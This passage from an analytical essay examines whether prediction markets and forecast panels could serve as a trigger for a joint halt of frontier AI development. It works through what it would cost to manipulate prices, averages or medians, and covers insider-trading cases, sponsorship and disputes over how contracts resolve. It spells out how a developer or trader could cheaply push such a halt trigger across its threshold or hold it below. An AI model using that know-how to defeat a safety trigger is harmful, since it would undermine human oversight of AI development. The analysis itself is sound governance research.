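| OpenAI announces AGI by the end of 2026 | Polymarket | June 2026 | $78,000 |
| Anthropic has the best AI model at the end of June | Polymarket | June 2026 | $1.82 million |
| Cost of renting AI chips (several contracts) | Kalshi | 27 July 2026 | $4.4 million |
| Which company has the best AI at the end of 2026 | Kalshi | 14 August 2026 | $8.72 million |
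| When Anthropic sells shares to the public | Polymarket | 28 October 2026 | $6 million |

Even the busy AI contracts account for a small part of the trading on these exchanges. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reported in January 2026 that sport made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's. One market on how often Elon Musk would tweet that week had drawn $686,000, almost nine times what the AGI contract had drawn by June.

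Volume also overstates how much money is at stake, because the same contract counts again each time someone resells it. Open interest, the number of contracts people currently hold, is a better guide. Kalshi's $4.4 million in notional chip-rental trading counts every contract at its full $1 payout, whatever the buyer paid. Only about 517,000 of those contracts were still open in late July.

A third measure is the spread, the gap between the best price a buyer can get and the best price a seller can get. In November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* showed $319,365 of trading on a set of possible valuations. For the favourite, $1.5 to $1.75 trillion, "yes" cost 68.3 cents and "no" cost 37.3 cents. Buying "no" at 37.3 cents is the same as selling "yes" at 62.7 cents, so the spread was 5.6 cents. A trader who bought "yes" and immediately sold it would have lost 8%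 of her money.

### Why distant questions stay thin

*When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, the crypto wallet Solflare's listing of the Kalshi contracts, puts the chance of an announcement at 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. A trader who thinks the chance before 2030 is 38% can buy "no" at 56 cents and expect it to be worth 62, a gain of 10.7%. If she has to wait three years, that is 3.4% a year, less than the 4% savings account in the earlier example. If she found the same error in a contract that ended in a month, she would expect to earn 10.7% by then and could look for another one.

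Some exchanges pay interest on open positions, which partly solves this problem, but in a thin market a trader who wants to sell early may still not find a buyer.

Other financial markets grow because firms want protection against losses. A company that rents thousands of AI chips knows roughly what a 20% rise in rents would cost it, and can buy contracts that pay out about that much. Even so, demand for chip-rental contracts is tiny. Traders exchange more than $70 billion in oil futures every day, according to Fortune, about 16,000 times what Kalshi's chip-rental contracts had drawn in total. A contract on an AGI announcement is a much worse hedge, since few firms could say whether the announcement would cost them money or make them money, let alone how much.

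Empiricrafting's *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, an essay from June 2026, describes a chicken-and-egg problem. Traders stay away because they cannot buy or sell without moving the price, and without them the price stays uninformative.

### The price of a push

The cost of moving a price is easiest to calculate where people trade with a pool of contracts instead of with each other. Suppose a pool holds both "yes" and "no" contracts and always keeps the product of the two numbers at a constant, k. The odds of the event, meaning the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, equal the number of "no" contracts divided by the number of "yes" contracts. When a trader pays in $100, the pool turns it into 100 contracts of each kind, because a "yes" and a "no" together always pay $1. It then gives her just enough "yes" contracts to bring the product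 back to k. The cost of raising the odds works out as:

cost = √k × (√new odds − √old odds)

If √k is $10,000, moving the price from 13 to 50 cents costs about $6,100. The odds are 0.149 at 13 cents and 1 at 50 cents, and their square roots are 0.387 and 1, so the cost is $10,000 × (1 − 0.387). The $10,000 is close to the liquidity figure for Polymarket's AGI contract, although that figure doesn't measure quite the same thing as √k.

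If 13% was the right probability, the manipulator's expected loss is about $3,300, because she receives about 22,000 contracts worth about $2,900 on average. Her expected loss is larger if the push sets off a halt that makes the milestone less likely, but she can't lose more than the $6,100 she paid.

Both figures rise in proportion to √k. The table also shows a smaller push, from 47 to 52 cents.

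| √k | Paid, 13 to 50 cents | Expected loss | Paid, 47 to 52 cents | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $6,100 | $3,300 | $990 | $50 |
| $1 million | $613,000 | $327,000 | $99,000 | $5,000 |
| $100 million | $61 million | $33 million | $9.9 million | $500,000 |

Small price manipulations threaten a trigger more than large ones. Someone who pushes the price from 47 cents to 52 to cross the threshold buys contracts at close to their true value, so she loses very little even in a deep market. Pushing the price from 52 down to 47 to block a halt costs about the same. Liquidity can therefore stop people from signaling a danger that nobody else believes in, but it does much less to stop them from moving a price across a threshold it is already near.

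AI developers could easily afford any of these sums. Anthropic had aimed for annual revenue of $30 billion by the end of 2026 and reached that rate, about $82 million a day, eight months early, according to Newsbeast's *Το ατελείωτο «Game of Thrones» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. The Sentinel essay proposed $1 million of liquidity for each of its 100 contracts. If that meant a √k of $1 million, the expected loss from the large push would equal about six minutes of Anthropic's revenue at that rate. If all $100 million went into one contract, the loss would equal almost ten hours of revenue. For the loss to equal a full day's revenue, √k would have to be about $250 million.

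Revenue is not profit, and a company might hesitate to spend even an hour's revenue on something that would embarrass it if it came out. But much more than a day's revenue is at stake. The Korea Times reports that the share sale could value Anthropic at $1.5 to $2 trillion. If a halt would cut that valuation by 1%, avoiding the halt would be worth at least $15 billion.

### Holding the price for 14 days

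With a 14-day average, the manipulator has to keep the price up, so the cost depends on how aggressively other traders trade it back down. Suppose the average uses one price a day, √k is $10,000, and the right price stays at 13 cents.

- If nobody trades against her, she pays once and the expected loss stays at $3,300.
- If other traders push the price down by 5 cents each night and she restores it each morning, her expected loss is about $12,300.
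- If they push it all the way back to 13 cents every night, it is about $46,000.

With a √k of $1 million, the last figure becomes $4.6 million, which is less than two hours of Anthropic's revenue. The averaging period can therefore multiply the cost by up to 14, but only if other traders push the price back every day. On Manifold, most of the price change from a small push remained after a week.

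The other traders also need more money than the manipulator. She paid $6,100, an average of 28 cents a contract, to push the price from 13 to 50 cents. To undo this, they have to buy about 22,000 "no" contracts at an average of 72 cents, which costs $15,900. Their expected profit is $3,300, or 21%, which should attract someone who is confident that 13% is right.

Correcting the small push earns a much lower return. Moving the price from 52 back to 47 takes about $1,000 and earns an expected profit of $50. If the contract has a year to run, $1,000 in a savings account at 4% would earn $40 with no risk, so the trader would be taking a risk for an expected extra $10. In a market a hundred times deeper, these sums would be a hundred times larger, but the return would still be 5%.

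### When there is no pool

Polymarket and Kalshi use order books, where people post offers to buy or sell a given number of contracts at a given price. To raise the price, a manipulator has to buy everything on offer between the current price and her target. No formula gives the cost, because it depends on what is on offer, which may not be much. Suppose the cheapest sellers of an AGI contract offer 2,000 contracts at 15 cents, 3,000 at 20, 1,000 at 40 and 500 at 49. She could buy them all for $1,545, about a quarter of what the pool would charge. New sellers may then appear within seconds, which would raise the cost, or the remaining sellers may withdraw because they suspect she knows something.

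She may not even need to trade. On Polymarket's page for Anthropic's valuation, the displayed chance of 65.5% is the midpoint between the best buying and selling offers, 62.7 and 68.3 cents. If the best offers on the milestone contract are 46 and 52 cents, the midpoint is 49. She could raise it to 51.5 by offering to buy at 51, and she would pay nothing unless someone sold to her. Developers could use the prices of actual trades instead, but a person with two accounts can trade with herself.

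The trigger could also require a minimum market depth. Developers might count a day's price only if moving it by 5 cents would have cost at least $1 million. This would rule out the AGI contracts of 2026 altogether. Opponents of a halt could then also block it by paying the main traders to withdraw their offers on enough days.

### Moving a median with extra accounts

To move a forecast aggregate, a manipulator needs forecasters instead of money. Suppose N people have given estimates, and a share s of them are already above the level she wants the median to reach. She adds m accounts, all with high estimates. The median reaches her target when half of all accounts are above it:

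sN + m = (N + m)/2, which gives m = N(1 − 2s)

If 20% of 200 forecasters are already above the target, she needs 120 accounts to move the median there. If 45% are, she needs only 20, so a median is also easiest to manipulate when the decision is close. Once the accounts have given their estimates, holding the median there for 14 days costs her nothing more. The accounts may eventually score badly, but she can abandon them long before then.

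Weighting the estimates can make manipulation easier or harder. Suppose a site gives more weight to recent estimates, and the 200 existing ones are so old that they count as much as 50 new ones. The manipulator then needs 30 accounts instead of 120. If the site instead gives a newcomer a tenth of the weight of an established forecaster, she needs 1,200. Giving more weight to forecasters with good records therefore helps protect against manipulation, but she could get around it by first building up records on easy questions. Requiring proof of identity would make it harder to create many accounts.

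A vetted panel closes this route because she can't add members and has to change the minds of existing ones. On a panel of 50 with 20% already above the target, she has to persuade 15 people, and each one she approaches might report her. If 45% are above it, she needs only three. Metaculus already pays a panel like this, its Pro Forecasters. According to a Metaculus employee's comment on the Empiricrafting essay, it chooses them from the top 0.2% of its users. They contribute to a tournament on how AI will affect jobs, which also offers $35,000 in prizes.

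As a trigger for a joint halt, a panel of named experts who publish their reasons looks harder to manipulate than any AGI contract that existed in 2026. An outsider can buy contracts anonymously but can't change an expert's published forecast that way. The organiser could still skew the result by choosing who sits on the panel.

### Paying for a deeper market

Empiricrafting proposes that AI companies, other large technology firms and philanthropic donors pay to get useful markets started. The proposed contracts would cover official employment figures and specific AI capabilities, such as scores on difficult tests. A funder could post offers on both sides of a contract, but would then hold contracts that may lose value. The essay recommends sponsorship instead, in which the funder pays other traders to post offers that narrow the spread or add depth. Polymarket already allows this.

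Sponsors don't set the price directly, because the traders still risk their own money. But traders who post offers mainly to collect the reward may withdraw them as soon as a large buyer arrives, just when the trigger most depends on them. Traders are also paid for adding depth whether or not anyone has learned anything about AI. As one commenter on the essay points out, a few big sponsors with similar views can produce a tight spread and plenty of volume without adding much information. The essay doesn't estimate how much sponsorship would be enough and calls for experiments to find out.

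Robin Hanson's market maker is an automated trader that always quotes a price, so people can trade even when others have withdrawn their offers. The sponsor chooses a number, b, and a larger b makes the price move less for a given trade. Raising the price of "yes" from p to p′ costs b × ln((1 − p)/(1 − p′)), where ln is the natural logarithm. If the market opens at 50 cents, the sponsor can't lose more than b × ln 2, or about 0.69b.

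A sponsor willing to lose $1 million can therefore set b at about $1.44 million. A manipulator would then spend about $800,000 to move the price from 13 to 50 cents, with an expected loss of $443,000. To raise that expected loss to a day of Anthropic's revenue, the sponsor would have to risk about $185 million. If the market opens at 13 cents, the same $1 million supports a b of only $490,000, because the sponsor can lose up to 2.04b if the milestone happens. The manipulator's expected loss then falls to $150,000.

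The sponsor's losses go to the traders who moved the price in the right direction, so that money partly pays for information. A funder with only a few million dollars would do better to put it all behind the one contract that developers have agreed to act on than to spread it over 100 questions. Even then, a small push is cheap. With $1 million at risk and an opening price of 50 cents, moving the price from 47 to 52 cents has an expected cost of about $7,200.

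### Whether more money makes prices more accurate

During the 2024 US elections, several exchanges with very different amounts of money ran contracts on the same events, so their accuracy can be compared. Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang (2025) studied more than 2,500 political markets, with about $2.4 billion in trades, on four of these exchanges during the last five weeks of the campaign. Prices predicted the outcome better than chance in 93% of the markets on PredictIt, 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. PredictIt did best even though it limited each trader to $850 per contract and had much less money than Polymarket, which did worst.

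This does not show that money makes prices worse, because a score of this kind depends heavily on which questions an exchange lists. Suppose two exchanges are each right 98% of the time on safe seats and 55% of the time on close races. If nine-tenths of the first exchange's contracts are on safe seats and nine-tenths of the second's are on close races, the first will be right about 94% of the time and the second about 59%. Contracts on the same election also tend to be wrong together, as do contracts on AI.

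A fairer comparison uses the same question on the same day. *Models, Markets, and the Forecasting of Elections* (2021), by Rajiv Sethi and co-authors, proposes a test in which an imaginary trader believes the probabilities from one source and trades at the prices of the other. If she makes money, her source contained information that the prices did not reflect. The paper compares PredictIt with *The Economist*'s statistical model during the 2020 election. The market did better several months before the vote, the model did better towards the end, and a simple average of the two beat both overall.

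AI developers could run the same test with a market and a panel of forecasters on AI questions that settle within months. The 2020 result also supports combining the two in the trigger, since they may make different mistakes. But traders in an AGI contract lack the polls that guide election markets, so they may need a bigger reward for doing research.

### One question and two prices

Clinton and Huang also found that prices for the same outcome differed between exchanges, so even busy markets can disagree. Chances to profit from these gaps were most common in the last two weeks of the campaign. The Information reported that prices on Kalshi and Polymarket implied an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI in the following year.

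A gap of 4 points can persist because traders earn little by closing it. A trader who buys "yes" at 11 cents on one exchange and "no" at 85 cents on the other pays 96 cents and receives $1 a year later. Her return is 4.2% before fees and the spread, about what a savings account pays. She could also lose on both contracts if the exchanges disagree about whether an announcement counts, because their rules differ. Polymarket can rely on a consensus of credible reporting as well as on OpenAI's statements, whereas the Kalshi rule, as Solflare shows it, mentions only OpenAI.

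The money may soon spread across more exchanges. *AI Disruption Has Plenty of Opinions. Now It Has a Prediction Market* (Webster, 2026) announced a regulated market on the effects of AI, run by the trade publication PYMNTS and Crypto.com.

If developers tie their trigger to one exchange, a manipulator only has to move the price there. If they average two exchanges, she can get the same effect by moving the cheaper-to-move price twice as far. Requiring both prices to reach 50 cents makes a halt more expensive to cause, but someone who wants to prevent one only has to hold down whichever price is cheaper to move. If developers use the median of three sources, she has to move two of them, whether she wants to cause a halt or prevent one. One of the three could be a vetted panel, so that buying contracts on one exchange would not be enough.

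## Insiders, sponsors and the neutrality of the price

The companies trying to reach an AI milestone employ the people who know most about whether it is close. If these employees trade, the price moves towards what they know and becomes a better warning. But some of them decide when a model comes out or what their company announces, so they can change the outcome to suit a bet.

### Bets placed before the news

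In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Its signers included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Ten days before publication, someone who knew of the plan opened a Manifold market on whether a well-known statement on AI risk would appear by the end of the month.

Traders without inside information quickly pushed the price down to 10%. Several people who had seen the statement then bought "yes". Some of them agreed not to buy above 55% so that they could keep buying cheaply without giving themselves away, and insiders filled the comments with jokes to make the high price look like a prank. One of the site's best forecasters was 95% sure that somebody had inside information, but he still bet against a May release and lost. When the statement went online, the price was 59%,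 although some traders had known the date for a week. Their trades pushed the price in the right direction, but they had good reason to buy slowly, which is a problem if the price is meant to give early warning.

Manifold's users bet Mana, but later cases involved real money. In early 2026 OpenAI fired an employee who, according to an internal message, had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". The company has not named the employee or described the trades, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which excerpts a WIRED report from February. Unusual Whales, a financial data company, flagged as suspicious 77 positions in 60 accounts, dating back to March 2023. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that these included bets on the release of GPT-5. Insiders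 may therefore be part of the reason the price of a GPT-5 contract rose four days early. Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) reports that 13 new accounts bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI launched its browser.

These patterns are suspicious but don't prove that anyone at OpenAI placed the bets. Anyone who searches years of trades for well-timed bets will find some that were merely lucky.

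In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges that Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer who lives in Switzerland, used confidential search data to bet on Google's list of the most searched people of 2025. Prosecutors say he risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket between October and December and made about $1.2 million. The market gave the eventual winner, the singer D4vd, almost no chance when Spagnuolo bet on him, according to the complaint quoted in ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026). But he allegedly bet only hundreds of dollars on D4vd, according to CBS News' *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading* (2026), and far more against people he expected to lose.

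Legal 500's *Prediction Markets And Market Misconduct* (2026) describes two cases from outside the technology industry, which the table sets beside the others.

| Trader | Subject of the bets | Profit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI employee | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Dismissed by the company |
| 60 accounts flagged by Unusual Whales | OpenAI products and leadership | No total reported | Suspicion only |
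| Michele Spagnuolo, Google engineer | Google search rankings | About $1.2 million | Charged in May 2026; has asked the court to dismiss |
| Gannon Ken Van Dyke, US soldier | Capture of Venezuela's president | More than $400,000 | Charged; pleaded not guilty |
| Gabriel Perez, White House teleprompter operator | Words in presidential speeches | $107,539 | Regulator found misuse of information; settled |

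### When a trader controls the outcome

George Santos, a former member of Congress, traded Kalshi contracts on whether he would attend the State of the Union address in February 2026. Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading in State of the Union* (2026) describes how he bought "yes", posted a question about which suit to wear, and sold when the price jumped. He later posted a video insisting he would attend, started buying "no" about 40 minutes afterwards, and then announced he was watching the speech from an airport.

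In July the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of these exchanges, settled its first case of market manipulation on a prediction market, against former Rep. George Santos. He gave up about $17,500 in profits, paid a penalty of the same size and accepted a three-year trading ban without admitting or denying the findings, according to The Block's *Former Rep. George Santos agrees to pay $35,000 in CFTC settlement*.

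An AI executive could do something similar with hints about AGI, since Polymarket's AGI contract depends on what OpenAI announces. Changes in timing would be harder to spot. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a company announces a milestone by 31 December, the company plans to do so on 30 December, and "yes" trades at 90 cents. An employee who can delay the announcement by two days could buy "no" at 10 cents and collect $1. The delay would do her company almost no harm, and outsiders would have trouble telling it from an ordinary delay.

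*On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) analyzes a market in which the two people who decide the outcome can also bet on it. The two could be lab directors, each with a private clue about whether a milestone has been reached. They trade one after the other with an automated market maker, starting from a price of 50 cents. Then each publicly declares "yes" or "no". The contract pays $1 if both say yes, 50 cents if they disagree and nothing if both say no.

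If the first director raises the price, she will say yes, because that makes her bet pay more. The second director can go along with her by pushing the price to $1 and saying yes too, or bet against her by pushing it back to 50 cents and saying no. Under one common payment rule, going along pays him at least as well as betting against her if she has stopped at 75 cents or lower. So she stops at 75 cents and takes three-quarters of their joint profit.

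The final price is then perfectly accurate, since the contract pays $1, but it is almost no evidence of whether the milestone was reached, because the second director ignores his own clue and the first uses hers only to guess which way he leans. She gives up this strategy only if he is very unlikely to trade, in which case he declares what his clue suggests. If she thinks there is a 75% chance that his clue points to yes, she gives it up only when his chance of trading is below about 5%.

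Chakraborty and Das intended this as a worst case. Their players care only about trading profits, whereas a lab director has far more at stake in what her company announces than in a contract with $78,000 in trades. A deeper market makes it more expensive for outsiders to push the price, but it also makes inside knowledge more valuable and betting more tempting. Suppose a sponsor risks $1 million on Hanson's market maker, which opens at 50 cents, and the price then falls to 13 cents. An insider who knows that the milestone is coming could buy until the price reached 90 cents, paying about $3.1 million and collecting $5.9 million.

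### The dispute over banning insiders

Robin Hanson has long argued that prediction markets need insiders more than any other traders, because the purpose of these markets is to reveal what people know. If an AI company's staff see a milestone coming a year ahead, their trades could trigger a halt long before anyone publishes an evaluation. Commodity markets have always worked partly this way. JD Supra's *Prediction Market Surveillance* notes that material information has been a key input to prices since swaps and futures began.

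Other traders pay for this information, as the economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom showed in 1985. Suppose a milestone has a 50% chance, one trader in ten knows whether it will happen, and the rest buy or sell at random. If the milestone is coming, 55% of orders will be to buy, and if it isn't, 45% will be. A buy order therefore raises the estimated chance to 55%. To break even, a dealer has to sell at 55 cents and buy at 45 cents. Ordinary traders lose an average of 5 cents a contract each time they trade, or 15 cents if three traders in ten are insiders.

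The same orders make the price more accurate. If one trader in ten is an insider, the estimated chance rises to 88% once buyers outnumber sellers by ten. On a busy contract, ordinary traders might accept their losses because they enjoy trading. AGI contracts have so few traders that if some left, the price could become almost meaningless.

Employees may also have good reason to keep the price down. Someone with $5 million in company shares would lose $50,000 if a halt cut the company's value by 1%. That is more than she could have made in June 2026 by buying Polymarket's AGI contract until its price reached 50 cents, even if she had known the announcement was coming. An employee who fears an accident might still buy to warn the public, but publishing a warning would be clearer.

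The Center for AI Safety asked the creator of the Manifold market to delete it, because an early leak could have spoiled the launch. Companies that expect leaks tell fewer people, so a developer that wanted to stop bets might restrict the results of its safety tests to a few executives, leaving fewer employees who could raise the alarm. Foreign governments can also learn from suspicious trades. When a federal judge let the case against Van Dyke go ahead, she cited reports that foreign adversaries routinely study prediction markets for clues about US operations, according to Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026).

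Hanson's argument is strong when people only want an accurate forecast. But a joint halt also needs every developer to take the price seriously on the same day, and in Choo and colleagues' experiment, suspicion of manipulation alone led managers to underuse good information. It therefore seems better to keep the developers' employees out of a market used as a trigger. The developers could learn what their employees know from safety evaluations, or from a regular anonymous poll of technical staff at all three companies, with no money at stake.

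### What the law and the exchanges forbid

US law allows some trading on inside information in these markets. Legal 500 explains that under CFTC Rule 180.1, such a trade is generally unlawful only if the trader deceptively uses confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. An AI engineer who has signed a confidentiality agreement would probably owe that duty. A company that bet on its own release date might not, because it can't misappropriate its own plans. Akin Gump suggests that this is why the CFTC accused Santos of manipulation instead of insider trading.

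Kalshi's rules go further and bar anyone who has any influence on the outcome, "no matter the scale and importance of the influence". That would exclude engineers who work on frontier models, and probably outside evaluators and officials who can delay a release. Once the developers have tied a halt to the price, anyone whose trade moves the price also influences whether the milestone happens. Read literally, the rule would ban all of these traders, so Kalshi would have to write an exception.

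Enforcement depends on knowing who the traders are. Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and passed that number in the first quarter of 2026, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026). For election contracts, Kalshi compares traders' names with public lists of campaign staff, but AI companies publish no such lists. Insurance Journal's *Google Engineer Charged With Insider Trading on Polymarket* (2026) reported that Polymarket's main exchange is outside US oversight and sometimes lets customers register without identity checks. Its terms bar US customers, but some say they have used software to hide their location.

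Polymarket says its referrals led to the arrests of Van Dyke and Spagnuolo. Popular Information's *Polymarket celebrates insider trading scandal* replies that Van Dyke's indictment credits reports in the press and on social media. It also argues that he was unusually careless, and that someone who spread small bets over several old accounts, or passed the information to a friend, might never be caught. The publicly known cases can't show whether careful insiders escape detection, because they include only people who were noticed.

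The courts have not yet decided how far the law reaches. On 26 October 2026 the judge in Van Dyke's case ruled that the ban on misusing confidential information applies under the commodities law. She left it to the trial to settle whether his contracts were swaps, a type of financial contract that the law covers. In June the court had tentatively set the trial for 7 December (Gokmen, 2026, *Trial date set for US soldier in $400K Maduro prediction market case*).

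Spagnuolo's lawyers argue that his bets were ordinary gambling, that a foreigner betting on a foreign site is outside US jurisdiction, and that the search data had no commercial value to Google. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) quotes a financial regulation expert who expects the question of whether such bets are ordinary gambling to reach the Supreme Court. The argument about value matters because, under a 2025 appeals ruling, confidential business information is property only if it has commercial value to its owner. Google described the data as marketing material that all employees could look up. Prosecutors would probably find it easier to show that a secret release date or test result for a new AI model had commercial value.

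The CFTC is also changing its rules. In June it proposed a rule on event contracts, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), and by 23 November it had sent a final rule to the White House (Jarvis, 2026, *CFTC's Prediction Market Plan Under White House Review*). The rule could affect which contracts exchanges may offer. If Kalshi had to withdraw the milestone contract before its deadline, the developers would have no price to act on, so their agreement would need to name a replacement in advance.

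### Markets that AI companies help to pay for

Empiricrafting's proposal that AI companies sponsor markets would bring in money, but it would give sponsors new ways to interfere. A developer that pays traders to post offers could stop paying as the price approached 50 cents. If the trigger ignored days when the market was too thin, the developer could prevent the halt without making a trade. Developers could avoid the problem by giving an independent body the full sum at the start, with no right to take it back.

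They could instead put the money into Hanson's market maker, which can't withdraw when the price becomes inconvenient. But the market maker takes the other side of every trade, so a developer that funded it would arguably be trading on its own milestone, and Kalshi forbids even indirect trading of that kind. On 3 December the CFTC proposed standards for exchanges' incentive programs (Jarvis and Keely, 2026, *CFTC Proposes Prediction Market Incentive, Marketing Rules*), and these may also restrict what sponsors can do.

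Exchanges benefit from AI companies in other ways too. ChatGPT has shown Kalshi's football odds, and Google announced that its finance site would show odds from Kalshi and Polymarket. An exchange that gained customers this way would have a reason not to offend OpenAI or Google when it wrote a contract's rules or decided a disputed outcome. A rival asked to stop training because of that exchange's price could fairly object, even though a commercial link is not evidence of bias. The developers could require the exchange to disclose such links and let an outside body choose the contract's wording.

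### Traders in other countries

Some governments don't allow their residents to use these exchanges. Spain has blocked Kalshi and Polymarket over gambling licences, and India blocked Polymarket on 21 May 2026, according to tportal's *Googleov inženjer optužen za malverzacije na Polymarketu oko Year-In-Search za 2025*. Mainland China bans almost all gambling outside state lotteries and prohibits cryptocurrency trading, which Polymarket depends on. Researchers there who thought the price was wrong could not legally trade to correct it, so much of what they know would be missing from the price.

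A Chinese developer might still accept the price. Companies around the world base decisions on oil prices and bond yields from markets where they never trade. But a company would need more trust in a price that can stop its research, and this one would come from an exchange whose contracts a US agency can restrict. Officials in Beijing might suspect that Americans had pushed the price up to slow China down. Moving the contract to an offshore exchange would not help much, because officials in Washington could suspect anonymous traders there of the same thing.

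A forecast panel avoids the gambling ban because its members stake no money. Suppose China and the United States each choose ten forecasters, and a halt is due only when the median of each group reaches 50%. Neither country could then impose a halt on the other, but either could block one by choosing sceptics. If the rule used the average of the two medians, group medians of 80% and 20% would trigger a halt, and each country would have a reason to choose forecasters with extreme views. Forecasters from other countries could hold the deciding votes if both governments agreed on who they were.

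## Disputes over whether a milestone was reached

Someone has to rule on whether a milestone was reached before a contract can pay out, and traders price the contract according to the ruling they expect. The result of a football match leaves little room for dispute over the ruling, but people can agree on every fact about what a company has built and still disagree about whether it is AGI, and therefore about who should be paid.

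### How three sites settle a question

On Polymarket, a proposer states the outcome and puts up a bond, typically about $750. If nobody objects within about two hours, the exchange pays the winners. Anyone who disagrees can challenge the proposal by putting up an equal bond. A first challenge normally restarts the process, and a second sends the question to a vote among holders of the cryptocurrency UMA, which takes several days. Only approved accounts can make the initial proposal, according to ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026), a page on a site that grades contract rules.

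Astral Codex Ten explains that each staked UMA token counts as one vote and that voters on the losing side forfeit some of their tokens. The penalty should encourage honesty if voters expect each other to look for the truth. But it punishes disagreement with the majority even when the majority is wrong, so a voter who thinks "yes" is correct but expects "no" to win does better by voting "no".

A large token holder can exploit this. In March 2025, token holders ruled that Ukraine had agreed to a mineral deal with the United States, although the two governments did not sign one until the end of April. According to press reports, a single holder cast about a quarter of the votes, with roughly 5 million tokens in three accounts. Polymarket acknowledged that the ruling had gone against users' expectations but gave no refunds. At an illustrative price of $1 each, that many tokens would cost about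 $5 million, which Anthropic takes in as revenue in about an hour and a half, and the buyer would still own them after the vote.

Kalshi decides outcomes itself. According to Astral Codex Ten, a staff member with good judgement decides whether the facts meet the contract's criteria. Kalshi's standard contract terms allow it to review an outcome at its own discretion, and to set the payouts if it can't determine the outcome. This is quicker than a vote, and the CFTC supervises the exchange, but traders have to trust a company that may do business with the AI developers whose milestones it rules on.

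Metaculus administrators resolve a question by applying its criteria and fine print. They can also declare it ambiguous if the facts remain unclear, or annul it if the question is flawed. In either case, Metaculus doesn't score the forecasts. Forecasters don't bet money on the site, so they have less reason to dispute a ruling, but developers who had agreed to a halt based on the question's outcome would have plenty of reason to dispute it.

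### A price on the ruling

Suppose an AI milestone has a 40% chance of happening by the deadline. If it happens, the chance of a "yes" ruling is only 90%, because the evidence may be incomplete. If it doesn't, there is still a 20% chance of a "yes" ruling, because a weaker result might be accepted. The contract is worth 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 20, or 48 cents. Now suppose the exchange publishes a clarification that makes it easier for weaker results to count, and the 20% becomes 30%. The contract is now worth 54 cents, so the price has crossed the developers' 50-cent threshold without any news about AI.

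Once the facts are known, traders are forecasting only the ruling. In 2025 Polymarket ran a contract on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. On 24 June he arrived at a NATO summit in a black jacket with matching trousers, which many news outlets called a suit. Traders traded more than $200 million on the question, and token holders eventually ruled "no". Everyone had the same photographs, so people who traded after the summit were betting on whether the outfit would be ruled a suit.

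An AI contract in the same position could mislead developers in both directions. A price of 50 cents might mean that the milestone had an even chance of being reached within a year, or that it had arguably been reached yesterday and nobody knew how the exchange would rule. Developers might want to halt in either case, but they would need to do so much faster in the second.

A contract can also settle before its 14-day average price passes the 50 cents needed to trigger a halt. Suppose the price has stood at 12 cents, a disputed test result raises it to 60 cents for six days, and the exchange then rules "yes". The average is about 33 cents when trading stops, so no halt is due. If the developers have agreed to count a contract settled as "yes" at 100 cents, the average passes 50 cents on the third day after the ruling. If they haven't, one of them could claim that the trigger was never met,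 even though the milestone had officially been reached.

Polymarket's token holders can also split the payout so that each side receives 50 cents a contract. If traders became confident of a split, the price would settle at 50 cents, which is the threshold in the running example. The developers would then have to halt because the question was badly written. They could avoid this by choosing a different threshold or by agreeing not to count days after a formal dispute begins.

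### "Welcome to the AGI era"

By September 2026, traders could bet on whether OpenAI or any other company would announce that it had achieved AGI. The contracts had similar titles but quite different rules. The last column of the table gives one interpretation of how each contract's rules would apply to what OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said on 3 September.

| Contract | Key words | Who must make the announcement | Do Brockman's remarks qualify? |
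|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, OpenAI by the end of 2026 | "announces that it has created an artificial general intelligence" | OpenAI or an official representative | Arguable |
| Kalshi, OpenAI by various dates | "announces that they have attained AGI" | OpenAI | Probably not |
| Kalshi, any company by various dates | "must explicitly state that the company has achieved" AGI | Any company with enough press coverage | No |

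At the GPT-6 Astra briefing, Brockman told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, Axios reported. He expected people to look back on this period as when AGI was created, adding that "it might be about this model". Information Age also quotes him as saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and he ended with "Welcome to the AGI era".

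A trader who held "yes" on Polymarket had a serious case. Brockman is OpenAI's president, and he said at an official product launch that he believed the company had done it. The rules also allow for "a consensus of credible reporting", and the Axios headline attributed the welcome to OpenAI, not to Brockman personally. A trader who held "no" could reply that a personal belief is not a company announcement, and that someone who says it "might" be this model and leaves the verdict to users has not announced anything. The "no" reading seems better, but token holders would have had to choose between the two, and the rules don't specify which source prevails if OpenAI and the press disagree.

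Information Age reported that AI experts questioned Brockman's claim. Their objections matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to halt, but they hardly affect these contracts, which don't require AGI to exist and pay if a company makes an announcement, even a false one. Metaculus's question about weakly general AI has the opposite weakness, because it requires a system to pass tests that people might never run.

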